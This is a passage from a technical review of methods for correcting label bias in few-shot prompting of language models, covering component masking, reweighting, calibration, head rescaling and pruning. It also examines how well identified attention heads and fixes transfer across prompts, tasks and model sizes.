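UniBias either keeps a component or removes it. Neither works well for the many components that combine a constant bias towards one label with useful information about the query. Chang and colleagues instead multiply each component's contribution by a learned number, a method they call component reweighting. They had noticed that a single component can classify more accurately than the whole model. On SST-2, the best component of Llama-2-7B classified 91.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 75.8% for the full model. They picked that component using the test labels, which inflates its accuracy, but the gap still suggests that weighting all components equally wastes information.

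### How component reweighting works

1. Split 12 or 24 labelled examples into three or four demonstrations, balanced across the labels, and a training set.
2. Run the model on each training example with those demonstrations in the prompt, and store every component's direct contribution to each label's score.
3. Give every component a weight of 1, then adjust the weights by gradient descent on the stored numbers.
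4. For a new query, run the model with the same short prompt, multiply the contributions by their weights, and choose the label with the highest total.

With $g_{j,y}(x)$ for the direct contribution of component $j$ to label $y$, the reweighted probabilities and the training loss are

$$P_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j w_j\, g_{j,y}(x)\right)}{\sum_z \exp\left(\sum_j w_j\, g_{j,z}(x)\right)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_w(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

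The first part of the loss, the cross-entropy, is small when the right labels get high probabilities. The second part, an L1 penalty, pulls each weight towards zero, which discards components that do not help. Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 throughout.

With two labels and 20 training examples, the stored contributions for Llama-2-7B come to about 42,000 numbers. Training therefore needs no further runs of the model and takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. Answering a query takes about as much computation as it does with a four-demonstration prompt.

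Learning 1,057 weights from 20 examples risks overfitting, since many sets of weights would fit the examples perfectly. As a check, Chang and colleagues applied the method to a Llama-2-7B with random, untrained parameters. The resulting model scored 51.4% on SST-2 and 25.0% on the easy ARC questions, about chance on both. The gains therefore depend on what the model learned in training, not just on having many weights to adjust.

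The loss also shows how reweighting treats label bias. For two labels, let $g_{ij}$ be the contribution of component $j$ to the margin on training example $i$, and $p_i$ the probability of the correct label. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i (1-p_i)\, g_{ij} - \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j).$$

A component gains weight if it supports the right label on examples where the model is unsure or wrong. Suppose the model leans towards "positive", so most of its errors are on negative reviews. Ignoring the penalty, components that always favour "negative" then gain weight and components that always favour "positive" lose it, whether or not they caused the lean. Reweighting is therefore partly calibration, and a low weight is not evidence that a component causes bias.

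### Why a weight of zero is not the same as masking

Unlike masking, reweighting changes only the final sum of component outputs, so later components still receive the original signal. For example, heads that suppress copied labels produce the same output as before. The effect of a new weight is also known in advance.

Chang and colleagues also pruned components from Llama-2-7B. Pruning the 50 most accurate components, about 5% of the total, lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 75.8% to 53.4% and on AGNews from 70.0% to 26.8%. Pruning the 50 least accurate ones raised AGNews to 72.6% but lowered SST-2 to 72.3%. Accuracy on SST-2 may have fallen because later layers depend on some of these components, even though the very worst ones push the output away from the right answer. But SST-2 accuracy varies so much between prompts that a fall of 3.5 points is weak evidence for this.

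### A large lead over prompting, a small one over calibration

The table gives accuracy averaged over eight tasks when each method has the same 24 labelled examples. Prompting puts all 24 in the prompt, while the other two methods use three or four as demonstrations and train on the rest.

| Model | Prompting | Trained calibration | Reweighting | Lead over prompting | Lead over calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
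| Llama-2-7B | 63.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The lead over prompting exists partly because the models use long prompts poorly. Mistral-Instruct-7B scored 75.0% with three or four demonstrations, and adding 20 more lowered its accuracy. This decline accounts for almost half of the 5.1-point lead. Choosing the examples most similar to each query did not help Llama-2-7B either. Its accuracy was 59.4%, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the chosen examples often had unbalanced labels and caused majority label bias.

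Trained calibration is the fairer comparison because it learns from the same examples as reweighting but uses only the output. It multiplies each label's probability $p_y$ by a learned weight $v_y$ and predicts the label with the largest product. If the weights are positive, this gives the same predictions as adding a fixed amount, $\log v_y$, to each label's log-probability. Trained calibration achieves about two thirds of reweighting's average gain over prompting.

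Most of the remaining lead comes from two tasks, AGNews and MNLI. On AGNews, reweighting beat calibration by 9.7 points in Llama-2-7B, 6.8 in Llama-2-13B and 2 to 3 in the other models. On MNLI, it led by 1.4 to 3.6 points. On the other six tasks, its average lead was 0.2 points, and each method won 12 of the 24 comparisons. Access to model internals might matter more when there are more labels, since AGNews has four and MNLI three, but ARC-Easy also has four, and calibration did better there in three of the four models.

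Chang and colleagues found that rescaling's overall lead over calibration was statistically significant in every model, with both 12 and 24 examples (p-values from 0.0001 to 0.047). The 120 accuracy scores pooled in each test are not independent, because the 15 prompts for each task combine five sets of examples with three templates. Differences on just one or two tasks can also make a pooled test significant.

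Reweighting has a clearer advantage in stability. In Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 15 prompts, averaged over the tasks, was 9.6 points with prompting, 7.9 with calibration and 5.3 with reweighting. On AGNews, it was 11.8 points with calibration and 2.1 with reweighting. One AGNews template left the whole model at 39% accuracy while some of its components still exceeded 70%, and shifting the output by a fixed amount evidently made poor use of those components. As with UniBias, though, the method fits new weights for every prompt, so no single set of weights made the model stable.

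### What a fixed shift can remove

If $b_j$ is again the constant part of a component's contribution and $s_j(x)$ the part that changes with the query, the weighted score of "positive" over "negative" is

$$D_w(x) = \sum_j w_j b_j + \sum_j w_j s_j(x).$$

If component $k$ has no varying part, changing its weight from 1 to $w$ changes the total by $(w-1)\,b_k$ on every query. Subtracting $(1-w)\,b_k$ from the output has the same effect, so for this prompt, rescaling the component has no advantage over correcting the output. Subtracting $\sum_j b_j$ from the output removes the constant parts of all components at once, without anyone having to find them.

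A fixed shift to the output fails when a component's error depends on the query. In a hypothetical example, one head detects a review's sentiment, while another pushes the prediction towards "positive" for long reviews and "negative" for short ones.

| Score for "positive" over "negative" | Sentiment head | Length head | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good, long review | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Good, short review | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
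| Bad, long review | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Bad, short review | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

The length head has no constant bias, so calibration subtracts nothing and the model gets two of the four reviews wrong. Even the best possible shift gets one wrong, because the bad long review scores higher than the good short one. Giving the length head any weight between −0.6 and 0.6 classifies all four correctly. More generally, if a good and a bad review have the same total score, no correction based only on that total can separate them.

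Correcting the output removes recency bias only while the prompt stays the same. In that case, a head that always adds the same amount for the last label contributes a constant, which a shift can cancel. If the order of the examples changes, the shift has to change too. In the film-review example at the start, the bias towards "positive" was 1.2 nats in the original order and −0.8 in the swapped one. Applying the first correction to the swapped prompt leaves a bias of −2.0, and the model answers "negative" every time. Setting the weight of the copying head to zero would work in both orders.

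Component reweighting does not automatically find this better solution, because it trains on one fixed prompt. In that prompt, a head that copies the last label can't be distinguished from an MLP that always favours the same word, so training may offset the head's bias by lowering the MLP's weight instead. Training on several orders of the demonstrations would distinguish the two.

### Output corrections that depend on the query

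Some systems choose new demonstrations for every query, so the majority label and the last label can change each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimating the bias separately for each query then takes a great deal of computation, while ignoring the changes misses part of the bias. Rescaling the components responsible for the bias would avoid this computation if the same weights worked across prompts.

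One of the calibration methods Guo and Yuan tested sets the cutoff for each query to the model's score difference on that query without demonstrations. This output correction can remove bias that depends on the query, such as bias caused by a tweet's vocabulary, if the bias is also present without demonstrations. However, it also subtracts any correct signal the model extracted from the query alone.

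Liu tested ordinary contextual calibration on an extreme bias, in which all of Pythia-1B's demonstrations had the label that was wrong for the query. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on classifying animals, but stayed at 0% on a negation task. Liu concludes that the arithmetic failure was pure label bias and the negation failure was not. In the main experiments, however, accuracy covers only queries whose right answer is the label missing from the demonstrations, and a large enough shift would make the model give that label every time. If the calibration test used the same measure, it is too weak to support Liu's conclusion, because the model may have reached 100% on arithmetic without being able to tell the classes apart, and may have stayed at 0% on negation only because the estimated shift was too small.

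Calibration also needs a known, finite set of labels, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, so it cannot be used for free-form text. Chang and colleagues' experiments are also limited to such label sets, but they suggest extending reweighting to longer answers by repeating it at every token.

### Learning a slope as well as a shift

Output corrections can be more flexible than a shift. Supervised calibration, the method proposed in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, compares each label $c$ with a reference label. If $m_c(x)$ is the difference between their log-probabilities, the corrected difference is

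$$L_c(x) = w_c\, m_c(x) + b_c.$$

Fixing the slope $w_c$ at 1 gives the usual shift. A negative slope reverses the model's preference between the two labels, which helps if the model is usually wrong about them. The method needs no data beyond the demonstrations. It puts some of them in the prompt, has the model label the others, and learns the slopes and shifts from the results.

Supervised calibration's F1 score was on average 11.1 points higher than the uncorrected model's and 7.1 points higher than batch calibration's, across nine datasets and three models of about 7 billion parameters. On SST-5 with eight demonstrations, it raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 24% to 44%, while the other calibration methods reached only 25%. The learned slope between "negative" and "very negative" was −0.19, so the model tended to confuse the two in a consistent direction.

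Supervised calibration also averages its predictions over several subsets of the demonstrations, which accounts for part of the gain, probably by reducing the effect of any one order. With four demonstrations, the method took 23 seconds to label 256 queries using one subset of each size and 135 seconds using six, compared with about 10.5 seconds for the simpler methods. A version that learned only the shift also beat the simpler methods, and adding the slope improved it further.

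With two labels, a positive slope gives the same predictions as a shift, because the rule still compares one score with one cutoff. A slope adds something only if it is negative or there are more than two labels, and neither would help with the length head above. A slope might still explain some of reweighting's lead on AGNews and MNLI, where Chang and colleagues' trained calibration could learn only one multiplier per label. Comparing reweighting with supervised calibration on the same examples would show how much of that lead requires access to the model's internals.

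### Rescaling heads while the model runs

Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, also learn one number per component, but for attention heads only, and they apply it inside the model. A layer's heads add

$$\sum_h (1+\beta_h)\, h(x)$$

to the residual stream, so later layers respond to the change, as they do with masking. The $\beta_h$ start at zero and the penalty pulls them back there, which keeps the heads as they were. Chang and colleagues' penalty instead pulls the weights towards removing components.

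With ten labelled examples, this method averaged 75.0% over six tasks and four models, compared with 71.2% for the best of three common fine-tuning methods. With 100 examples, it was slightly behind the best fine-tuning method. It compares less favourably with putting the ten examples in the prompt.

| Accuracy, prompting → rescaled heads | SST-2 | AGNews | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
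| GPT2-XL | 72.0% → 86.7% | 44.0% → 60.6% | 42.0% → 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.9% → 90.5% | 68.3% → 75.1% | 56.7% → 56.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.7% → 92.6% | 86.7% → 84.6% | 50.2% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% → 94.2% | 86.9% → 85.7% | 54.6% → 50.2% |

Rescaling produced large gains only in the two weaker models, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on two of the three tasks. A model that already uses its demonstrations well has little to gain from rescaling and can overfit with so few examples.

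Oikarinen and colleagues train on the ten examples in random orders and have the model predict every label in the sequence. A head that always copies the previous label is wrong about half the time on a balanced two-label task, so training should tend to weaken it. In principle, this solves the problem of training on one fixed prompt. But they report accuracy without counting the predicted labels or comparing orders, so it is unknown whether the method reduces recency bias.

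One of their heads could be acting as an adjustable label bias. In Llama-3.2-1B, training strengthened head 11 of layer 14 for detecting phishing links but not for the other tasks they analysed. At the end of the prompt, this head attended only to the word "Phishing", whether or not the link in the query was malicious. They interpret it as a phishing detector, but if the head's output is also nearly the same for every link, strengthening it only moves the cutoff between labels, which calibration could do by correcting the model's output.

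Steering vectors also intervene inside a model, but they add a fixed vector to the residual stream instead of rescaling what is already there. The same vector can affect queries differently because later layers process it together with the rest of the input. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested vectors derived from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely in size between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. The study did not cover few-shot label bias, but for a constant offset, subtracting a number from the output is safer because it has the same effect on every query.

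## How far the findings and fixes carry over to other prompts, tasks and models

UniBias searches for components to mask again for every prompt, and component reweighting learns new weights each time. A fixed list of heads or neurons would take less compute to use and be easier to check. But it can work only if the same components still cause the bias when the prompt, task or model changes.

### New demonstrations and new templates

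Chang and colleagues tested how stable the accuracy of each component of Llama-2-7B is when the prompt changes. They measured how accurately each component alone classified test examples under two prompts, then correlated the two lists of accuracies. The second prompt had different demonstrations, an unrelated template or a slightly edited template. For the slight edits, they took the worst of three templates and made small changes, such as adding a space, removing a line break or changing the label words, that raised the whole model's average accuracy by at least 10 points.

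They also compared the five most accurate components under each prompt, measuring overlap as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the table, BoolQ involves answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and QQP involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

| What changes | SST-2 | BoolQ | QQP | AGNews | ARC | Average correlation | Average overlap |
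|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Template, small edit | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Template, random choice | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

An overlap of 0.54 means the two lists share three or four of their five components, and 0.11 means they share about one. The list of useful components therefore stays mostly the same when the demonstrations change, but not when the template changes. On QQP, a component's accuracy with one template barely predicts its accuracy with another.

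Small edits to a prompt template can change the model's accuracy far more than they change the accuracies of its components. On AGNews, the model's accuracy was 39% with one template and 89% with another, yet the component accuracies under the two templates had a correlation of 0.81. Many components could still classify the news stories under the worse template, so much of the failure must have come from how their contributions added up.

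All these correlations concern accuracy, which is a poor measure of label bias. On a balanced two-label test, a component scores 50% whether it always predicts "positive" or always predicts "negative". If changing the template switched a component from one to the other, its bias would reverse but its accuracy would stay the same. Correlating how often each component predicts "positive" across templates would detect the switch.

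Chang and colleagues plotted that measure for SST-2 and for Yelp, a set of business reviews. Most of the components they had classed as accurate, inaccurate or label-biased on SST-2 behaved similarly on Yelp. This is direct evidence that label-biased components can carry over, though both datasets ask whether a review is positive. Carrying over to new label words is harder, because a value vector that favours "positive" over "negative" need not favour "good" over "bad". Llama-2-7B's overall preference for the positive word reversed when the labels were "satisfied" and "disappointed".

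### New datasets and opposite instructions

An accurate component usually remains accurate on a similar dataset. Chang and colleagues used the best component from one dataset, on its own, to classify examples from another. In Llama-2-7B, the best component for SST-2 scored 94.9% on Yelp, where the full model scored 84.7%. The best component for MNLI outscored the full model on MedNLI, a medical version of the same task, in all four models, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. On a set of edited BoolQ questions, the single component outscored the full model only in Llama-2-13B, and by only 0.3 points.

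In 11 of these 12 tests, the component came within 2 points of the best one for the new dataset. It beat the full model in seven. The gains were largest in the two Llama-2 models, which combine their components' contributions less well than newer models do.

A change of instruction can make a harmful component useful. Mistral-Instruct-7B scored 76.8% when it had to choose the more plausible of two explanations for a story, but only 40.6%, below chance, on a similar task that asked for the less plausible one. Component accuracies on the two tasks were negatively correlated (−0.60). The worst component on the first task scored 58.7% on the second when Chang and colleagues used it alone. Removing that component to improve the first task would therefore have removed one of the few that worked on the second.

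### Masking the same eight heads on six datasets

Zhou and colleagues repeated the UniBias search with five draws of demonstrations per dataset and counted how often it flagged each component. Some heads and MLP vectors came up repeatedly, across different prompts for one dataset and across different tasks. The researchers then masked the same eight heads in Llama-2-7B on six datasets, with no new search.

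The table compares this with masking heads chosen for each prompt and with the full method, which also masks MLP vectors.

| Accuracy (%) | Nothing masked | Same eight heads | Heads chosen per prompt | Full UniBias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.32 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| MMLU | 41.73 | 44.20 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 68.00 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| RTE | 66.21 | 67.37 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
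| MR | 89.37 | 92.43 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 77.60 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| Average | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.54 | 74.84 |

The fixed list gained 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the full method. Choosing heads separately for each prompt added only 0.6 points on average, nearly all of it on TREC. SST-2 and TREC together account for more than 60% of the fixed list's total gain.

Masking the eight heads also made accuracy more stable. Averaged over the six datasets, its standard deviation across the five draws of demonstrations fell from 5.4 points to 2.3, the same as with full UniBias. Since the mask never changed, this suggests that masking a fixed set of components can make a model less sensitive to its demonstrations. One plausible reason is that the eight include head 29 of layer 16, which attends to the last label whichever label that is, so masking it helps whatever the order of the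 demonstrations.

However, UniBias had identified these eight heads on tasks like the ones in the test, so the result may exaggerate how well masking them would work on a new kind of task. A stronger test would choose the heads on some datasets and measure accuracy only on others. It would also mask random sets of eight heads for comparison, and include labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning a model can only learn from the demonstrations. If any of the eight heads copy labels, masking them could reduce accuracy with these arbitrary labels even if it does not with "positive" and "negative".

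Ali and colleagues tested the transfer of their pruning more fairly, because most of their test tasks were quite unlike the vowel-counting task they used to choose the neurons. Choosing neurons on other tasks gave similar gains, so the benefit does not depend on something peculiar to counting vowels. However, each task could have selected different neurons, so the similar gains do not show that one set of neurons causes copying in general.

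### Heads that matter only for some label words

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that a list of heads identified with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", was badly incomplete for ordinary words. Gao and Gao kept only the listed heads, replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position, and tested prompts whose labels were class names, such as "animal" and "food". Qwen3-4B kept about a quarter of the part of its margin that follows the demonstrations. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two other small open models, kept a little under half.

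A further search on the natural labels added 110 heads in Qwen3-4B, for a total of 189. Many of the strongest additions attended to demonstrations with the right label. With arbitrary labels, they attended in the same way but contributed almost nothing to the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can copy a familiar word like "animal" than an arbitrary token. Studying label copying only with "foo" and "bar" would therefore miss more than half of the heads that matter with real labels.

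### The same roles in three models

Head numbers don't correspond across model families, so only roles can carry over. Gao and Gao looked for the same roles in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted a role as replicated if the same intervention had a clear effect in the same direction and a matched control had almost no effect. They allowed effect sizes to differ, and the sizes varied by up to a factor of three.

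All three models store the class of each demonstration's text at its label and have upper-layer readers that copy the matching labels. The models differ in where the readers act (layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen and 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama) and in what happens to the readers' output. The table adds the other two models to Gao and Gao's Qwen3-4B experiment, in which they changed the class of one demonstration's text and copied only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. In the last row, they also held the inputs to the last attention and MLP layers fixed.

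| Change in margin (nats) | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed demonstration | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Twenty readers' outputs only | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| Same, with late inputs held fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, more than 60% of the readers' effect passes through the last layers. In Llama, holding those layers fixed did not reduce the effect, so its readers seem to affect the answer directly. Masking late MLP vectors could therefore interfere with label copying in Qwen and SmolLM3 but not in Llama.

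The brakes, which are heads that write against the answer and the last label, are much harder to find in Llama. Gao and Gao ablated each of 288 heads separately, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. But ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin on new prompts with twelve demonstrations by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. With six demonstrations, the gain was 0.57 nats, compared with 0.16 for random heads.

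The models also differ in how readily they copy a label when no label in the prompt repeats. Llama answered with one of the labels on 67% of such prompts, and Qwen on 10%. In Llama, the heads with the highest induction scores reduce copying by keeping the readers' attention on the first position, and ablating them raises the margin by about 1 nat. In most accounts induction heads support copying, so classifying a head as an induction head does not reliably predict the effect of removing it from a new model.

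### Model size and instruction tuning

Gao and Gao repeated the search in four sizes of Qwen3, ablating one head at a time in the upper half of each model. "Exchanged" again means that the two classes' natural names are swapped.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads whose removal lowers the margin | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Heads whose removal raises the margin | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
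| Margin with exchanged labels (nats) | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Total suppression of word meaning (nats) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Both kinds of head exist at every size. Their counts are not fully comparable across sizes, because the search covered 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the larger ones. Larger models follow swapped labels better and have stronger heads that suppress the words' ordinary meanings (last two rows). Removing those heads should therefore do more harm in a larger model when a user gives familiar labels new meanings.

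Within the Qwen3 family, even the positions of some heads carry over. The 4B and 8B models, both with 36 layers, share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes, including head 30 of layer 25 and head 23 of layer 28. The two smaller models, both with 28 layers, share their two strongest brakes and nine reader positions. This is far more agreement than chance would produce. Gao and Gao could not tell whether the agreement comes from the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task itself. If the pattern holds more widely, a list of heads from one model would be a good starting point for searching another model in the same family with the same number of layers.

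Instruction tuning left the heads' roles largely intact. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruction-tuned version. With arbitrary labels, removing these heads lowered the margin as much as removing every head. With natural labels, keeping only these heads preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none.

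The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and the part that follows word meaning were both about 2.5 times as large in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model. Removing the unlisted heads in layers 16 to 27 raised the word-meaning part by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model. A mask might therefore carry over to an instruction-tuned version, but weights or corrections fitted to the base model would probably need refitting.

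The best components also change during training. Chang and colleagues tested 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on AGNews. Some components classified well early on, while the whole model's accuracy still fluctuated greatly. But the components that were best at the end of training were not the best before about step 75,000, so a list from an early checkpoint would miss some of them.

### UniBias on newer and larger models

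A method's benefit can vary greatly between models, even when the search for components is repeated from scratch in each. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, UniBias helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but often harmed the Qwen model of the same size. They also tested it on Qwen3-32B.

The table shows their results averaged over the same seven benchmarks, with PriDe, the output correction, for comparison. For response pairs, consistency is the share of pairs on which the model made the same choice in both orders. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of the 24 possible orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

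| Average (%) | Accuracy, unmodified | UniBias | PriDe | Consistency, unmodified | UniBias | PriDe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 43.6 | 62.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

On Qwen3-32B, UniBias raised consistency on six of the seven benchmarks and accuracy on five. Accuracy rose most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (40.4% to 46.9%), and fell only on MT-Bench (78.5% to 76.5%). The harm UniBias did to Qwen3-8B therefore does not extend to all Qwen3 models or all newer models. PriDe improved average consistency and average accuracy in all three models without changing their internals, which makes it the safer choice for this kind of task.

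Llama's large gain partly reflects a weak starting point. It scored 35.0% on JudgeBench, where always choosing the first response would score 50% because every pair appears in both orders. Letting the unmodified Llama model reason step by step before answering raised its average accuracy to 59.6% and its average consistency to 66.7%, a larger gain in consistency than UniBias produced.

JudgeBench also shows that evening out the labels can leave the underlying problem in place. Zheng and colleagues compared how often Llama was right when the correct response was A and when it was B. UniBias reduced the spread between these rates from 0.216 to 0.050, the lowest of all the methods they tested. But consistency was only 23.0%, so the model apparently kept the same letter on most pairs when the responses swapped places, A for some pairs and B for others. The UniBias search looks for even average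 scores, which such a model can produce although the content of the responses rarely decides its answer.

Training the model to resist order bias worked better than UniBias. Zheng and colleagues showed the model each question in several orders during reinforcement learning and rewarded it for correct answers and for choosing the same content each time. When it answered without reasoning first, the trained Llama model averaged 67.3% accuracy and 74.9% consistency. These results show how much order bias UniBias left in the same model. However, the training changes the weights and needs at least thousands of examples, so it can't replace a quick correction to a few-shot prompt.

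Qwen3-32B is the largest model on which any study discussed here tested masking, pruning or rescaling to correct label bias. None tested these fixes on the largest current models.

### What pruning does to the rest of the model

A mask can stay switched off outside the task it was made for, but pruning changes everything the model does. Ali and colleagues checked for this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, its perplexity is

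$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

Pruning the copying neurons raised perplexity by less than 2% in most of the models tested. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82, which is an increase in loss of about 0.12 nats per token. The side effects on MMLU and on retrieving information from long texts were mostly small.

Pruning greatly worsens Llama-3-8B's performance on ordinary text, for a gain of only one point on the word-form tasks with four demonstrations. This is also a problem for using the method on better models, because few-shot gains shrink as accuracy rises, while the damage to performance on ordinary text evidently need not. A developer who wanted to prune a model permanently would have to measure both effects. The same is true of permanently masking the eight common heads, since accuracy on six classification datasets doesn't measure performance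 on ordinary text.

### How strong is the evidence for what a head does?

A fix is more likely to carry over if researchers are right about what the component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four tests of such claims:

1. Necessity: removing the head harms one task more than others.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
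3. Repair: after the head's removal, restoring its original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the head's output from one prompt into another makes the model perform the first prompt's task.

Quirke applied these tests to attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times, so the results do not concern label bias. No head passed all four tests. The transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

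In one example, removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. But moving it between two prompts that asked for the same operation raised the corresponding score by more, 1.338 nats, so the head carried general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

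The failures do not rule out that some head could pass. Adding a known function vector raised success from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect some transferable states but might miss others.

Most studies of label bias rely on the first test. Halawi and colleagues' false induction heads pass a demanding version of it, because they outperformed random heads on 14 tasks that were not used to select them. Gao and Gao's readers come closest to passing the fourth test. Moving the readers' outputs between prompts changed the margin in all three models, while moving random heads' outputs in SmolLM3 and Llama changed it by at most 0.16 nats. However, these are average changes in the margin, and Quirke also requires the answer to change. The evidence for the brakes comes from removing them.

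The transfer test also works better for components whose label bias varies between prompts than for those whose bias is constant. If a head copies the last label, moving its output from a prompt that ends in "positive" to one that ends in "negative" should push the answer towards "positive", while moving it between two prompts that both end in "negative" should do little. But an MLP that adds 0.2 nats for "positive" on every prompt would fail the fourth test, because its output is the same in both prompts and exchanging the two outputs changes nothing. For such components, removal with matched controls is more useful.

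*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a method that searches for heads behind social bias and masks them. The models had to say, for example, whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it chose a group. According to the study, the label bias that UniBias addresses has only the word "bias" in common with social bias, but the study's checks are still useful because both methods score heads, select a set and switch it off.

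Masking the selected sets did not make Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less unfair. In one case the rate of unfair answers seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the outputs could not be classified, so the masking had damaged the model. In Qwen, masking random sets from the same layers gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, so conclusions drawn from a single random set would have depended heavily on which set was tested.

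The study recommends testing at least ten random sets of heads, checking for damaged output and, where possible, testing the opposite set. In this study, the opposite set was the heads that scored highly when the model declined to choose a group. Masking those heads made the models refuse less often, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect.

Few studies of label bias would pass all of these checks. Tighidet and colleagues compared entropy neurons with 100 random sets. Yu and Ananiadou's experiment includes a good test of opposites, since zeroing the "foo" heads pushed answers towards "bar" and zeroing the "bar" heads did the reverse. UniBias has neither control. Damage is also harder to notice in classification, because comparing the probabilities of two label words always produces an answer, even if the model gives nearly all of its probability to other words after masking.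 Reporting the total probability of the label words before and after masking would be a simple safeguard.

The most relevant warning is that heads selected for one property may instead be responding to the wording of the prompt. In Qwen, the scores used to select heads correlated almost perfectly with response length (−0.95), and several further checks seemed to confirm that the heads tracked length. The researchers then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief answers, while the wording of the prompt explained 64% across all the answers. UniBias could make the same kind of error because it selects heads under a single prompt, so a head that responds to the template can appear to favor a label regardless of the prompt.
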